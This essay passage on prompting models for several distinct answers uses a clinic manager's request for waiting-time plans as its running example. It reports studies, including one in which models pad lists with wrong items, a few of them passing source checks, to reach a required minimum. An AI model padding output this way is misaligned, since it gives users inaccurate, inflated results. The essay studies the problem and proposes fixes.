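A precise request can exclude an answer that the person would have liked. The clinic's manager asked for fewer *days* of waiting, which ruled out the plan to let patients wait at home. If most complaints are about an hour in a crowded waiting room, that plan may have been the best of the seven. A vaguer request would have allowed it. People who don't yet know the possibilities can't be expected to write a rule that covers them all.

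Petrov and colleagues' results suggest that unforeseen answers are common. On average, 24 per cent of the models' correct solutions used a method that matched none of the human solutions the researchers had collected. The collection was incomplete, so these methods weren't necessarily new to mathematics. But a checker that accepted only methods from the collection would have rejected all of these solutions. This is a reason to specify how answers should differ, such as by method, without listing the permitted methods. Doing so doesn't help with the plan to wait at home, which fell outside the manager's definition of waiting.

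Stating the purpose does help there. The manager could add, "Patients are complaining about waits, and I want to offer the owners several remedies." This gives the model grounds for suggesting a plan that violates the literal wording of the request. But a purpose is harder to check than a rule, because two graders may disagree about what serves it. The model also has to work out the requirements that the purpose implies. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but they did so inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when the model was updated. Putting every requirement in one prompt didn't solve the problem, because models followed long, complex instructions less well. The manager's 67 words are probably too few to cause that difficulty, but a page of exclusions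 might cause it.

The manager could also reserve one of the five places on the list for a plan that differs in some way the request doesn't mention. That leaves four places for the other plans, and the only check on the reserved one is whether the manager finds it useful.

Another remedy is to have the model state the relation it used. It could begin, "I counted two plans as different if they free up appointments in different ways," and give each plan a short label, such as "fewer missed appointments". Two plans with the same label are then easy to spot, and a manager who had another relation in mind can say so. This adds a few lines to read and perhaps a second request. The model can also choose a relation to suit a list it has already written. If the list contains three kinds of reminder, for example, it could give the relation as "different ways of contacting patients", which would make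 all three count as different. Asking for the relation before the list makes this harder, but someone still has to check that the plans differ in the stated way.

### Letting the model return fewer

*Padding to k* (2026) measured how much requiring a minimum number of items contributes to padding. Models had to extract items, such as quotations or names, from documents that contained fewer than the minimum. The share of lists that were too long was 34.5 per cent when the prompt didn't show the minimum and 55.4 per cent when it did. The extra entries were wrong items, not repeats of right ones, so the failure is more of validity than of difference, but a request for several different answers creates the same pressure to reach a number. Most of the extra entries were real text from the document, and about half of them passed a check that they came from the source.

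On average, adding a line saying that fewer items were fine cancelled the effect of the minimum. Letting models write "N/A" in the empty places, while still enforcing the minimum, worked less well and left half the lists padded. Sending a short list back with an error message made padding much more common, so an automatic checker that only demands more answers can cause the padding it was meant to catch. All the models had downloadable weights, and closed models may pad less.

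Allowing the model to return fewer answers also has a drawback. With the extra line, models missed some items that were in the document. In a request for ideas, where nobody knows how many exist, such omissions would be harder to notice, and a model might stop at two plans when it could have found five with a little more effort. The manager can limit this by asking for the rejected candidates and, for each, which plan it repeats or which condition it breaks. The reply might then list phone reminders as a repeat of text reminders, and a manager whose older patients don't read texts could restore the phone reminders.
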